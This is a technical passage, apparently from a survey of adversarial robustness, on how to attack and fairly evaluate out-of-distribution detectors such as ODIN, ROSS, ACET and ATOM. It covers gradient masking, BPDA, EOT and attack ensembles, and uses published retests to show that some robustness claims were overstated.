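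Vashagh and Razavi-Far take the opposite position, that a credible evaluation attacks each detector directly and reports how often the attack succeeded, so that a weak attack isn't mistaken for a robust detector. Azizmalayeri and colleagues also call for attacks through the whole detector. Both groups are right about papers that claim robustness against an informed attacker, since a detector can do well at the first level and fail completely at the fourth. A bad result at the first level is still informative, and it is easy to obtain. The position of Lorenz and colleagues is reasonable when a paper claims less. *TriScore*, for example, claims robustness only against attacks that do not adapt to the detector.

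## Attacking through preprocessing, temperature scaling and random noise

Some detectors change the image before scoring it, rescale the network's outputs or add random noise. An attack that ignores these steps may follow the wrong gradient or get none at all. ODIN, one of the most widely tested detectors, both changes the image and rescales the outputs. Liang, Li and Srikant (2017), in *Enhancing the Reliability of Out-of-Distribution Image Detection in Neural Networks*, designed it to run on any trained classifier without retraining. It computes a score in three steps:

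1. Divide the logits $s_k$ by a temperature $T$ before the softmax, which gives $p_k(x;T)=e^{s_k(x)/T}/\sum_j e^{s_j(x)/T}$. Call the largest of these $c(x;T)$.
2. Shift every pixel by a small amount $\eta$ in the direction that raises $c$: $\tilde x = x+\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}\big(\nabla_x\log c(x;T)\big)$.
3. Run the shifted image through the network and use $h(x)=c(\tilde x;T)$ as the score. Accept the image if the score is above the threshold.

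The shift looks like a step of PGD, and it raises the score of every image, ID or OOD. It helps detection because it raises some scores more than others. To first order,

$$\log c(\tilde x;T)\approx \log c(x;T)+\eta\,\|\nabla_x\log c(x;T)\|_1,$$

so the gain is $\eta$ times the sum of the absolute gradient values over all pixels. Liang, Li and Srikant found that ID images tend to have larger gradients than OOD images with the same score.

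On unaltered images, ODIN can work very well. With a DenseNet trained on CIFAR-10 and crops from TinyImageNet as OOD data, it lowered FPR95 from 34.7% for plain confidence to 4.3%. With a Wide ResNet, FPR95 fell only from 38.9% to 23.4%. When the DenseNet was trained on 80 of the CIFAR-100 classes and the other 20 served as OOD data, FPR95 fell only from 84.1% to 81.1%. Typical settings are $T=1000$ and $\eta$ around 0.0014, about a third of one brightness step in an ordinary image file.

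### Whether temperature hides the gradient

Dividing the logits by 1,000 might seem to leave an attacker with almost no gradient. The derivative of the log score in the top logit is

$$\frac{\partial \log c}{\partial s_{\max}}=\frac{1-c}{T}.$$

A higher temperature increases the denominator, but it also makes the softmax less confident, which increases $1-c$. The table shows the result for ten classes with logits $(10,0,\dots,0)$.

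| Temperature $T$ | Score $c$ | Derivative of $\log c$ | Derivative of $T\log c$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1 | $3\times10^{-42}$ | $3\times10^{-43}$ |
| 0.5 | 0.99999998 | $4\times10^{-8}$ | $2\times10^{-8}$ |
| 1 | 0.9996 | 0.0004 | 0.0004 |
| 5 | 0.45 | 0.11 | 0.55 |
| 100 | 0.109 | 0.009 | 0.89 |
| 1000 | 0.1009 | 0.0009 | 0.90 |

For this image, the gradient at ODIN's usual temperature is about twice as large as at $T=1$. It is small in both cases, but this doesn't affect PGD's signed steps, which use only the gradient's sign.

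Temperature also affects attacks whose step length is proportional to the gradient. A step size tuned at $T=5$ moves the image about 120 times less at $T=1000$. Fixed stopping rules can also end an attack too early. At $T=1000$, raising the top logit's lead from 0 to 10 changes the score only from 0.1000 to 0.1009, so an optimiser that stops when the score improves by less than 0.001 stops at once. 16-bit arithmetic has only about 15 distinct numbers in that interval, so many small improvements are lost to rounding. An attacker can avoid these problems by computing $T\log c$ from the logits in 32-bit arithmetic. This gives the same ranking as the score, and its derivative is about 0.9 in the example.

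A low temperature can really hide the gradient. If the top logit leads each of the others by $\Delta$, then for small $T$

$$1-c\approx(K-1)\,e^{-\Delta/T}.$$

This is the softmax saturation described earlier, with every lead divided by $T$. With ten classes, 32-bit arithmetic rounds $c$ to exactly 1 once $\Delta$ exceeds about $19.5\,T$, and the contributions from the rival classes vanish once $\Delta$ is around $100\,T$. For a lead of 10 logits, these thresholds correspond to $T\approx0.5$ and $T\approx0.1$. Multiplying a zero gradient by $T$ leaves it at zero, so the attacker again has to use differences between logits.

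Temperature also changes what the score measures. For large $T$,

$$T\,(\log c+\log K)\approx s_{\max}-\bar s,$$

where $\bar s$ is the average logit. At $T=1$ the score depends mostly on the closest rival of the top class, while at $T=1000$ it depends on the lead over the average. For example, an attack on ordinary confidence would gladly replace the logits $(10,9,0,\dots,0)$ with $(6,0,\dots,0)$, because confidence rises from 73% to 98%. ODIN's score falls, since the average lead over the other classes drops from 9 to 6. The attack should therefore use the detector's own temperature, or $s_{\max}-\bar s$ if $T$ is large.

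### Differentiating through the input shift

The sign function in ODIN's second step is flat except where its argument crosses zero, so its derivative is zero almost everywhere. This is less of an obstacle than it sounds. The shifted image is the original plus the shift, and although the shift has no useful derivative, the original still does. Write $v=\eta\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla\log c(u;T))$ for the shift at the current image $u$. As long as no sign flips, $v$ is constant, and the chain rule gives

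$$\nabla_u\log h(u)=\nabla\log c\,\big|_{u+v}.$$

The attacker computes the shift, holds it constant and takes the gradient at the shifted image. One step against an OOD image $z$ goes as follows:

1. Compute $v$ at the current image $u$ with one backward pass.
2. Treat $v$ as a fixed number for every pixel and compute the gradient of $T\log c$ at $u+v$ with a second backward pass.
3. Move $u$, not $u+v$, by a signed step and project it back into the budget around $z$.
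4. Recompute the full ODIN score, including a fresh shift, and keep the best image so far.

Copying the shifted image into a new variable is an easy coding mistake. It cuts the connection to $u$, so the attack receives no gradient even though one exists.

Taking the gradient at $u$ instead of $u+v$ would miss part of the score. With $L=\log c$ and $H$ for its matrix of second derivatives, the gradient at the shifted point is approximately

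$$\nabla L(u+v)\approx\nabla L(u)+\eta\,H\,\mathrm{sgn}(\nabla L(u)).$$

The second term is the gradient of $\eta\|\nabla L(u)\|_1$, the bonus that ODIN gives to images with steep gradients. The attack therefore favors images that gain a lot from the shift as well as images with a high score. In networks built from piecewise-linear units, gradients jump at kinks, and no derivative captures those jumps, which is one reason to recompute the exact score in the fourth step.

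Holding the shift constant is a special case of backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (Athalye, Carlini and Wagner, 2018) introduced BPDA for defences with a step $f^i$ that has no useful derivative. The attacker finds a smooth function $g$ with $g(x)\approx f^i(x)$, then uses the real $f^i$ in the forward pass and the derivative of $g$ in the backward pass. The resulting gradients are slightly wrong, so the attack often needs more steps. Keeping the real $f^i$ in the forward pass matters, because in the paper's tests, using $g$ in both directions made the attack completely ineffective against one defence and many times less effective against another.

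Tramèr, Carlini and colleagues (2020) note in *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* that the identity $g(x)=x$ is often a good enough substitute for a step that cleans up the input. For example, rounding pixels to fewer brightness levels keeps the image close to the original, but the derivative of the rounding function is zero nearly everywhere. Sehwag and colleagues used a smooth substitute to attack feature squeezing, a detector that relies on such rounding, and evaded it with OOD images almost every time.

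An attack doesn't need a substitute for a preprocessing step that has an exact derivative. *Demystifying the Adversarial Robustness of Random Transformation Defenses* (2022) examined a defence with 26 random image transformations, 21 of them differentiable. One of the paper's attacks used exact gradients for those 21 and networks trained as substitutes for the other five.

BPDA becomes less reliable when preprocessing takes many steps. *One Man's Trash is Another Man's Treasure* (2019) proposed a classifier that moves each input by repeated signed gradient steps before classifying it. In the paper's own tests, BPDA found adversarial images when the number of steps was too small, and robust accuracy rose as inputs were moved further. ODIN's preprocessing is easy for BPDA by comparison, because it takes a single step about a twentieth the size of an 8/255 budget.

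### Attacks on ODIN in practice

In *ATOM*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2020) attacked ODIN as a baseline for their own detector. They ran ODIN on a DenseNet with $T=1000$ and, for CIFAR-10, a shift of 0.0016. Each attack took 40 PGD steps from a random start within 8/255. The figures are averages over six OOD sets.

| ID data | Clean AUROC | Attacked AUROC | Clean FPR95 | Attacked FPR95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
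| CIFAR-10 | 94.66% | 0.18% | 21.65% | 99.99% |
| CIFAR-100 | 83.62% | 0.14% | 56.77% | 100.00% |

The attack left out both the temperature and the shift. It maximised the average of $-\log p_k(u;1)$ over all classes, which moves the output away from equal probabilities. This works so well against ODIN because the objective simplifies to

$$-\frac1K\sum_k\log p_k(u;1)=\log\sum_j e^{s_j(u)}-\bar s(u).$$

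The first term on the right lies between $s_{\max}$ and $s_{\max}+\log K$, so for ten classes the objective is within 2.3 of $s_{\max}-\bar s$, which ODIN uses to rank images at high temperature. Chen and colleagues were therefore attacking almost exactly ODIN's score, although they didn't mention temperature. Their attack left out the shift, but this mattered little because the shift is so small.

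The same objective lowered the AUROC of plain confidence less, from 91.79% to 13.82% on CIFAR-10. A plausible explanation is that the confidence of many ID images and many attacked images rounds to exactly 1, and the resulting ties keep the AUROC from falling further. At $T=1000$ the ties disappear, and the attacked images score higher than the ID images.

The 2019 attack by Sehwag and colleagues got fewer OOD images past ODIN with the same budget. It had to move each image into a randomly chosen class, whereas Chen and colleagues let each image move towards whichever class was easiest. The OOD sets also differed, so the class requirement may not explain the whole difference.

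Chen and colleagues also ran an attack that needs no gradients, so preprocessing cannot block it by spoiling them. They applied 75 common corruptions, such as blur, noise and weather effects, to each OOD image and kept the version with the highest score. ODIN's AUROC on CIFAR-10 fell to 51.44%. The corruptions go well beyond a budget of 8/255, so this is a different threat model.

### Whether ODIN's shift helps the attacker

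An attacker who wants an OOD image accepted tries to raise its score, and ODIN then raises the score a little further. In effect the detector adds one more step to the attack, and this step may leave the attacker's budget. Apart from pixels that the shift pushes outside the valid range, the worst case obeys

$$\max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}h(u)\ \leq\ \max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon+\eta)}c(u;T).$$

At $\epsilon=8/255$ and $\eta=0.0014$, the shift adds at most about 4.5% to the budget.

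ODIN's preprocessing also raises the scores of the ID images used to set its threshold, so it helps an attacker only if it raises the attacked image's score more. Liang, Li and Srikant found that it raises scores more for ID images than for unaltered OOD images, but an attacker can search for regions where the score is steep. If the attacker is instead trying to lower an ID image's score, the preprocessing works against them.

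PRO, a detector from 2025, shifts images in the opposite direction from ODIN. It takes several small steps that lower a base score and uses the score at the end. These steps should reduce confidence more for OOD images than for ID images. If they found the exact minimum, the score would be $\min_{\|v\|_\infty\leq\eta}s(u+v)$ for a base score $s$, and its gradient would be $\nabla s$ at the minimising point, provided there is only one. An attacker can therefore adapt the attack on ODIN by running PRO's steps, freezing the total shift and taking the gradient at the final image. This gradient is approximate because PRO takes only a few steps.

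*A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* compares both detectors with their unshifted counterparts. The table shows AUROC under a 40-step PGD attack at 4/255 that either lowers the ID scores or raises the OOD scores. GEN is a score based on the entropy of the class probabilities, and fDBD estimates how far an input's features lie from the classifier's decision boundaries.

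| Detector | CIFAR-10, ID attacked | CIFAR-10, OOD attacked | CIFAR-100, ID attacked | CIFAR-100, OOD attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum softmax probability | 48.7% | 25.1% | 32.4% | 21.8% |
| ODIN | 50.4% | 25.9% | 27.8% | 31.4% |
| GEN | 52.4% | 24.1% | 23.2% | 23.3% |
| PRO with GEN | 71.9% | 41.3% | 24.0% | 22.8% |
| fDBD | 58.9% | 43.5% | 32.9% | 30.4% |
| PRO with fDBD | 72.4% | 47.6% | 38.8% | 28.4% |

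The paper argues that shifting scores up partly protects against attacks that raise them, and shifting scores down partly protects against attacks that lower them. The CIFAR-100 results fit this. ODIN does 9.6 points better than plain confidence when the attacker raises OOD scores and 4.6 points worse when the attacker lowers ID scores. PRO with fDBD has the opposite pattern. (The paper's text swaps ODIN's two CIFAR-100 figures. The figures here follow the order in its table, which fits both its argument and its results at 8/255.)

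The CIFAR-10 results fit less well. ODIN performs almost the same as plain confidence on both sides, and PRO improves GEN by 19.5 points on one side and 17.2 on the other. At 8/255, the benefit against raised OOD scores is small in absolute terms, with an AUROC of 10.5% for PRO with GEN and 5.6% for ODIN.

These comparisons don't isolate the effect of the shift, because ODIN also differs from plain confidence in its temperature. A proper test would keep $T=1000$ and set $\eta$ to zero. The paper computes gradients on "the base OOD scoring function being evaluated", so it is unclear whether the attacks on ODIN and PRO backpropagated through the shifts. If they didn't, both detectors may look stronger than they are, especially PRO, whose shift takes several steps.

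### Averaging gradients over random noise

A detector that adds fresh noise to every input has a score $h(u,\omega)$ that depends on a random draw $\omega$. An attacker who optimises against a single draw may find an image that works only for that draw. The attack should raise the average score instead:

$$\max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}\ \mathbb{E}_\omega\big[h(u,\omega)\big].$$

If $h$ is reasonably smooth and the distribution of the noise does not depend on $u$, the gradient can move inside the expectation. Averaging over $n$ independent draws then gives an estimate:

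$$\nabla_u\,\mathbb{E}_\omega[h(u,\omega)]=\mathbb{E}_\omega[\nabla_u h(u,\omega)]\approx\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\nabla_u h(u,\omega_i).$$

This is expectation over transformation (EOT). It was designed for random changes to the input, but Tramèr and colleagues point out that it works for any function with random components. Sehwag and colleagues used it for their printed traffic signs, averaging over lighting, angle and size so that the signs would still fool the classifier on the road.

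The gradient estimate is correct on average even with one draw, but PGD uses only its sign, and the sign of a noisy estimate is often wrong. Suppose the true derivative for a pixel is 1 and single draws are normally distributed around it with a standard deviation of 5. One draw then has the right sign 58% of the time, an average of 10 draws 74%, 25 draws 84% and 100 draws 98%. The attacker should average the draws before taking the sign, and draw new noise at every PGD step. When a detector combines noise with an operation that has no derivative, the attacker can combine EOT and BPDA by using an exact forward pass and a substitute backward pass for each draw.

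### ROSS and the median of noisy scores

ROSS, the detector that *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* proposes, makes 25 copies of an image and adds Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.1 to each. That is about three times the 8/255 budget. It computes a base score for every copy and takes the median $m$, together with the median absolute deviation $d$, which measures how much the scores vary. The final score is

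$$h_{\mathrm{ROSS}}=\min(\tau_0,m)+\max(0,m-\tau_0)\Big(1+\frac{\lambda}{d}\Big),$$

where $\tau_0$ is the value of $m$ that 95% of held-out ID images exceed and $\lambda=0.05$. Below $\tau_0$ the score is just the median. Above it, images get a bonus that grows as the scores of the copies become more alike.

At the threshold $\tau_0$, the bonus has no effect on which images ROSS accepts, because $h_{\mathrm{ROSS}}\geq\tau_0$ exactly when $m\geq\tau_0$. An attacker who only wants to get past that threshold can ignore $d$ and push the scores of 13 of the 25 noisy copies above $\tau_0$. Reducing $d$ can also help an attacker get past a higher threshold or lower the AUROC.

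In the main tests, the attacker raised the base score of the image without noise, and ROSS then scored the result. On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, with maximum softmax probability as the base score, ROSS raised AUROC from 3.76% to 52.65%, which is only slightly better than chance. It still accepted 89.83% of the attacked OOD images at the threshold that accepts 95% of ID images. On CIFAR-100, it raised AUROC from 5.73% to 37.54%. Attacks on ID images had similar results, so ROSS, unlike ODIN and PRO, is about as robust to attacks on ID images as to attacks on OOD images.

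The AUROC depends heavily on the amount of noise. The supplement to *A Robust Out-of-Distribution Detection Framework via Synergistic Smoothing* gives these AUROCs for ROSS with GEN on CIFAR-10 when the attacker raises OOD scores.

| Noise standard deviation | Clean | 2/255 | 4/255 | 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.025 | 91.2% | 77.7% | 55.7% | 18.9% |
| 0.05 | 89.6% | 79.3% | 66.7% | 43.9% |
| 0.1 | 84.7% | 78.8% | 71.6% | 54.3% |
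| 0.25 | 58.8% | 57.7% | 57.2% | 50.5% |

With little noise, the attack on the base score transfers to ROSS almost completely. With more noise it does less damage, possibly because the noise flattens the score, so that no small change to the image can move it far. The attack may also be optimizing the wrong function, since the best image for the noiseless score need not be the best once noise three times the size of the budget is added. Only a strong attack on the smoothed score can distinguish these two explanations.

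The supplement reports one attempt, an EOT attack on the whole of ROSS with $N=5$ and a budget of 4/255. It was weaker than plain PGD on the base score. The supplement attributes this to noisy gradients and cites Gao et al. (2022), where EOT had no advantage over PGD unless the noise was large, around 0.5. It also states that smoothing in ROSS does not cause gradient masking.

The experiment is too small to support that last statement. It used only five draws, and noisy gradients are a reason to average over more. The median makes the problem worse, because automatic differentiation returns only the gradient of the copy with the middle score. The bonus term adds at most one more copy. An attack that differentiates ROSS as written therefore evaluates 25 copies but uses the gradients of only one or two.

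A stronger attack would keep the median in the forward pass and replace it with the mean in the backward pass, so that every copy contributes. This is BPDA again, with the mean as the smooth substitute. Another option is to maximise a smooth count of the copies that pass the threshold,

$$\frac1n\sum_{i=1}^n\sigma\!\left(\frac{s(u+\omega_i)-\tau_0}{\gamma}\right),$$

where $s$ is the base score, $\sigma$ is the sigmoid function and $\gamma$ sets how sharply it separates passes from failures. A run with 40 steps and 100 draws per step needs 4,000 backward passes per image, which is affordable for a thousand small images. Starting from the image that PGD on the base score found, and keeping it if nothing better turns up, makes sure that the adaptive attack does not end up weaker.

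The supplement also reports that black-box attacks, which use only the detector's outputs, could not reliably lower ROSS's performance within 8/255, but it does not name the attacks or give the number of queries. The 52.65% is therefore an upper bound on worst-case performance, obtained by attacking a different function, and nobody has yet shown how much lower the worst case is. Median smoothing can also provide a proof, as "Reading a certificate" explains, but the ROSS figures are empirical.

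### A defect detector with random shifts

*Adversarially Robust Few-Shot Anomaly Detection with Vision Foundation Models* reports results for an attack that combines EOT and BPDA. Its detector cuts a product photograph into patches of 14 by 14 pixels and uses DINOv2, a pre-trained vision network, to turn each patch into a feature vector. It then compares these vectors with those of patches from a few defect-free photographs. A patch is suspicious if it is far from all of its reference patches. The image's score is the average over the most suspicious 1% of patches, and a higher score means the image is more anomalous.

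The defence has two parts. The first makes eight views of the image, one unshifted and seven shifted randomly by up to 7 pixels in each direction, and takes the median of their patch scores. A perturbation designed for one patch grid should lose some of its effect when the grid moves. The second part is a small network that moves altered features back towards clean ones.

The adaptive attack averaged gradients over 10 random shifts per step. It used BPDA for the shifting operation and differentiated through the second part directly. The table gives AUROC at 8/255 with four reference photographs per product. The attacker altered both normal and defective images.

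| Dataset | Clean, defended | PGD, no defence | PGD, defended | EOT with BPDA, defended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MVTec-AD | 97.7% | 25.8% | 76.2% | 67.1% |
| VisA | 89.5% | 24.9% | 61.8% | 62.5% |
| MPDD | 76.3% | 32.1% | 59.4% | 55.4% |

On MVTec-AD, an attack that accounted for the random shifts lowered the detector's performance by another 9.1 points, so plain PGD had overstated its robustness. The detector still performed far better than the undefended one. The paper concludes that the defence holds and that the adaptive attack rules out gradient obfuscation.

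That conclusion is too strong, for reasons a new test could check. Once the random amounts are fixed, shifting an image just removes some rows and columns. This operation has an exact derivative, so BPDA is unnecessary, and a poor BPDA substitute could assign gradients to pixels several places away from the right ones.

The attacks also never used the detector's real distance as their objective. Small perturbations easily change which reference patch is nearest, making the gradient unstable, so the researchers trained a small network to predict the distance and attacked its output. The predicted distances had a rank correlation above 0.85 with the real ones, but the network was trained only on patches from normal images. Its predictions may be worse for defective patches, where an attacker trying to hide a defect has to start. An attack could avoid relying on the network by using a soft minimum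 over the real distances, or by moving each defective patch's features towards a reference patch.

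## Attacking detectors whose gradients vanish

An attacker can replace a preprocessing step that spoils a detector's gradients, or average over random noise that does so. Training can also remove the gradients inside the network. Gradient masking is the general name for cases where adversarial inputs exist but a defence's gradients do not lead to them. It is a bigger problem for OOD detectors than for classifiers, because robust detectors are deliberately trained to keep their score constant around outliers.

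### Two training objectives that reward a flat score

ACET (Adversarial Confidence Enhancing Training) and ATOM (Adversarial Training with informative Outlier Mining) both train a classifier on labelled ID images $(x_i,y_i)$ and on a large collection of outliers $z_j$. Around each outlier they search for the worst image within the budget and reduce the loss there. ACET minimises

$$\frac1N\sum_i-\log p_{y_i}(x_i)\;+\;\frac{\kappa}{M}\sum_j\ \max_{u\in B(z_j,\epsilon)}\ \log\max_k p_k(u).$$

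The first term is the ordinary classification loss. The second, weighted by $\kappa$, pushes down the highest confidence near each outlier. The original 2019 version used smoothed noise as outliers. Bitterwolf and colleagues got much better results with photographs. They also replaced the log confidence with $-\frac1K\sum_k\log p_k(u)$, which is smallest when all classes are equally likely.

ATOM gives the classifier an extra class $K+1$ for outliers and minimises

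$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[-\log p_y(x)\big]\;+\;\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_z\Big[\max_{u\in B(z,\epsilon)}-\log p_{K+1}(u)\Big],$$

with $\lambda=1$. Its detection score is $1-p_{K+1}(x)$. The "mining" in its name concerns the choice of outliers. Before each pass through the training data, ATOM draws 400,000 outliers, sorts them by $p_{K+1}$ and keeps 100,000 consecutive ones. For CIFAR-10 it skips the 50,000 that look most in-distribution, because the outlier collection still contains some pictures of CIFAR-10 classes. For CIFAR-100 it skips 200,000.

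In both objectives, the second term is lowest when the score is the same everywhere within the budget. ACET reaches this minimum when every class has probability $1/K$, and ATOM when $p_{K+1}=1$. A detector that achieved this around every OOD image would be perfectly robust, and its gradient would be zero because no image within the budget would score higher. But the gradient is also zero when the score is constant only near the starting image and there are high-scoring images farther away within the budget. An attacker can't tell these two cases apart from the gradient at the starting image.

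Training can create such plateaus because it only approximates the maximum in the objective. Chen and colleagues trained both detectors with five PGD steps of 2/255 within a budget of 8/255. The loss penalises only the images that this short search reaches, so the network can lower the loss either by lowering the scores or by removing the gradients that guide the search. Chen and colleagues then tested the finished detectors with a longer version of the same search, using 40 steps of 1/255.

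Gradients can vanish completely in networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative inputs with zero:

$$x^{(l)}=\max\big(0,\ W^{(l)}x^{(l-1)}+b^{(l)}\big).$$

During backpropagation, a ReLU layer multiplies the gradient at each unit by 1 if the unit's input was positive and by 0 if it was negative. If every unit in the layer has a negative input, the gradient through the layer is exactly zero, and rescaling the score or switching to logits doesn't help. Connections that bypass a layer give the gradient another route, so networks such as ResNet and DenseNet are less likely to lose the gradient entirely than plain convolutional networks.

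Bitterwolf and colleagues explain why vanishing gradients matter more around OOD images. Around an ID image, an accurate classifier's output is unlikely to be constant for all perturbations within the budget. If all the units in a layer were off, the layer would give the same output for every input, and the classifier could not tell its classes apart. On outliers, however, training rewards the classifier for giving the same output for every input.

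ATOM's gradient can also vanish because of the softmax saturation described earlier. Chen and colleagues found that the outliers' values of $p_{K+1}$ soon clustered near 1 when they trained without mining. An attacker can avoid this problem, though not the previous one, by raising the margin of the best ordinary logit over the outlier logit.

### An attack ensemble for flat scores

Meinke and colleagues combined several attacks to deal with flat regions. For the CIFAR experiments the procedure was:

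1. Run APGD (Auto-PGD) for 500 steps, with five random restarts.
2. Prepare seven more starting points: a low-contrast copy of the image, three points drawn uniformly from the budget, and three copies of the image with Gaussian noise of standard deviation 0.0001.
3. From each of these, run 200 steps of PGD with momentum 0.9 and backtracking. The step size starts at 0.1. It halves whenever a step fails to raise the score and grows by 10% otherwise.
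4. Run Square Attack, which needs no gradients, with 5,000 queries.
5. Keep the highest-scoring image that any run found, and compute the AAUC from those scores.

Every run optimises the final detection score and keeps the image within the budget and the valid pixel range. The gradient-based part takes about 3,900 steps per image, almost a hundred times as many as Chen and colleagues' standard test. Because the attack requires so much computation, Meinke and colleagues ran it on only 1,000 images from most OOD sets.

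**APGD** removes the need to choose a step size. It starts with large steps and checks its progress at set intervals. If the score has stopped improving, it halves the step and goes back to the best image so far. Croce and Hein designed APGD to attack classifiers around ID images, so a tester has to replace its usual loss with the detection score. Meinke and colleagues had to leave it out for their larger ImageNet images because of a memory leak.

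**Backtracking** keeps the attack from getting stuck on a plateau, where the gradient is zero. Ordinary PGD accepts every step, even one that lowers the score, so it can step onto a plateau and stop moving. With backtracking, the attack undoes a step that did not help and tries a shorter one. Bitterwolf and colleagues had used the same rule earlier and found it necessary because PGD otherwise steps easily into regions without gradients.

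The initial step of 0.1 is ten times the budget of 0.01. If the attack uses the sign of the gradient, the first step moves nearly every pixel to the edge of its allowed range. After four failures in a row, the step is 0.00625, small enough to stay within that range. One failure cancels the increase from about seven successes, so the step shrinks quickly where the score is hard to raise.

**The starting points** matter because a run that begins on a plateau never moves. Adding more uniform random points is an inefficient way to get variety, because almost all of them lie at about the same $\ell_2$ distance from the original. For a colour image of 32 by 32 pixels (3,072 values) and a budget of 0.01, that distance is about 0.32. The copies with tiny noise lie at about 0.006. The low-contrast copy moves each pixel towards mid-grey by up to 0.01, which puts it near a corner of the budget, at about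 0.55.

Which starting points have a usable gradient depends on the network. On MNIST, with a budget of 0.3, Bitterwolf and colleagues found that large random perturbations often moved the image into a flat region of their GOOD models, so they started APGD within 0.01 of the original. For a second attack, they raised the contrast as far as the budget allowed, setting pixels above 0.7 to 1 and darkening all others by up to 0.3. In their experience, such images were more likely to have nonzero gradients. Meinke and colleagues later lowered the contrast on other datasets. A tester can try both raising and lowering it.

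**Square Attack** changes one random square of the image at a time. It sets each colour channel inside the square to the upper or lower edge of the budget, keeps the change if the score rises, and gradually shrinks the squares. It needs no gradient, and its changes are large enough to escape a small plateau. It can still get stuck, because it discards changes that leave the score the same. If leaving the plateau takes two squares together and neither helps alone, the attack will find them only by luck.

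Bitterwolf and colleagues also used transfer attacks, which the later ensemble does not list. They tested each detector on the images that worked best against other models, and on MNIST they also started PGD from those images. Without these attacks, a detector called CEDA, which is trained to lower confidence on unaltered outliers, looked much more robust than it was. The effect was weaker for Outlier Exposure, a detector with almost the same objective, so similar training can leave very different amounts of gradient masking.

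Two methods described earlier would also suit these detectors. One is to run a separate attack for each class. The other is BPDA, which can get a gradient through a dead layer if the attacker gives negative inputs a small slope in the backward pass.

Meinke and colleagues could check their ensemble of attacks on ProoD because its scores have proven upper bounds. On the main test sets, no attack could lower ProoD's AAUC by more than another 1.4 points. This is good evidence that the ensemble works on ProoD, but not that it works equally well on ATOM and ACET, which have different networks and training. Even on ProoD, the ensemble may have failed for uniform noise, where the CIFAR-10 AAUC was 94.7% but the guaranteed AUC was 35.0%. Meinke and colleagues suspect that a stronger attack could lower that AAUC and so close part of the gap.

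### The claims for ATOM and ACET, and the retest

Chen and colleagues reported that ATOM kept an AUROC of about 88%, averaged over six OOD sets, under attacks with a budget of 8/255. They also trained ACET as the strongest competitor. Meinke and colleagues downloaded these models and ran their own attacks with a smaller budget of 0.01. The classification accuracies in the two papers agree to two decimals for all four models, which confirms that both groups tested the same models.

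| Released model | Original test, 40 steps, 8/255 | Original test, 100 steps and 5 restarts, 8/255 | Retest at 0.01, range over four OOD sets |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 88.94% | 83.78% | 8.6% to 40.0% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 88.03% | 82.32% | 0.2% to 15.0% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 78.05% | 76.29% | 80.5% to 98.3% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 59.45% | 48.77% | 0.0% to 2.1% |

The case against ATOM holds even though the budgets differ. Every image within 0.01 of the original is also within 8/255, so the worst-case AUC at 8/255 cannot be higher than at 0.01. A low AAUC at 0.01 therefore refutes a claim of high worst-case AUC at 8/255 on the same data. But a high AAUC at 0.01 does not establish robustness at 8/255. ACET's CIFAR-10 model did well at 0.01, but it was trained for 8/255, and the retest reports no figure for it at that budget.

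The OOD sets also differ. The retest used the other CIFAR dataset, SVHN, classroom scenes from LSUN and smoothed noise, while the original six were SVHN, Textures, the scene collections Places365 and iSUN, and two versions of LSUN. SVHN is the only set they share, and it gives the cleanest comparison. (The original figure for ATOM on CIFAR-10 is worked out here from the six-set mean and the other five results.)

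| Released model | Clean AUROC on SVHN | Original test at 8/255 | Retest at 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| ATOM, CIFAR-10 | 99.6% | about 99.6% | 8.6% |
| ATOM, CIFAR-100 | 93.6% | 93.7% | 0.2% |
| ACET, CIFAR-10 | 95.3% | 69.4% | 87.6% |
| ACET, CIFAR-100 | 90.2% | 86.9% | 0.0% |

The original attack had no visible effect on ATOM. For CIFAR-100, Chen and colleagues report an AUROC of 93.68% and an FPR95 of 37.78% on SVHN images, both unaltered and after 40 steps of PGD. With a third of the original attack's budget, the retest made nearly every SVHN image score higher than nearly every CIFAR-100 image.

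The original attack maximised $-\log p_{K+1}$, which ranks images in the same order as ATOM's score, so its objective was suitable, but its search failed to find strong adversarial images. Running it for longer helped little, as 100 steps and five restarts lowered ATOM's averages by only 5 to 6 points. Meinke and colleagues report only the combined result of their ensemble, so it is unclear which part of it broke the models and whether dead layers or a saturated softmax had protected them.

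They describe the original claims as near-perfect AUCs. That fits ATOM's CIFAR-10 results on four of the six OOD sets, where its AUROC under attack was above 96%, better than the averages of 88%. Chen and colleagues also trained versions of ATOM with crops of ImageNet pictures as outliers, and reported near-perfect averages for these, 98.50% for CIFAR-10 and 96.57% for CIFAR-100. The retest covered the versions trained on 80 Million Tiny Images, a dataset its creators later withdrew over offensive labels. The original paper tested the ImageNet versions with the same PGD attack, so their figures are equally doubtful until someone tests them with a stronger one.

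The retest also undermines a conclusion about why ATOM works. Chen and colleagues compared ATOM with the same adversarial training on randomly chosen outliers. Mining raised the attacked AUROC from 68.64% to 88.94% for CIFAR-10 and from 58.84% to 88.03% for CIFAR-100. They took this as evidence that mining is important for robustness, but their attack missed most of the images that fool the mined models. Mining may have made the detector more robust, or it may only have made it harder to attack with PGD. To find out which, someone would have to run the full ensemble on both versions.

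### The same method in different hands

The good result for ACET on CIFAR-10 does not hold for every ACET model. Three teams each trained one, and all three models were tested with strong attacks at 0.01. Bitterwolf and colleagues attacked theirs with 500-step APGD, five restarts and transferred images. The other two were tested with the attack ensemble of Meinke and colleagues.

| Who trained the model | Network | Outliers | AAUC, CIFAR-100 | AAUC, SVHN | AAUC, LSUN classrooms |
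|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | DenseNet | Tiny Images | 80.5% | 87.6% | 95.0% |
| Bitterwolf and colleagues | Plain convolutional | Tiny Images | 74.5% | 88.0% | 91.2% |
| Meinke and colleagues | ResNet-18 | OpenImages | 4.0% | 4.6% | 3.7% |

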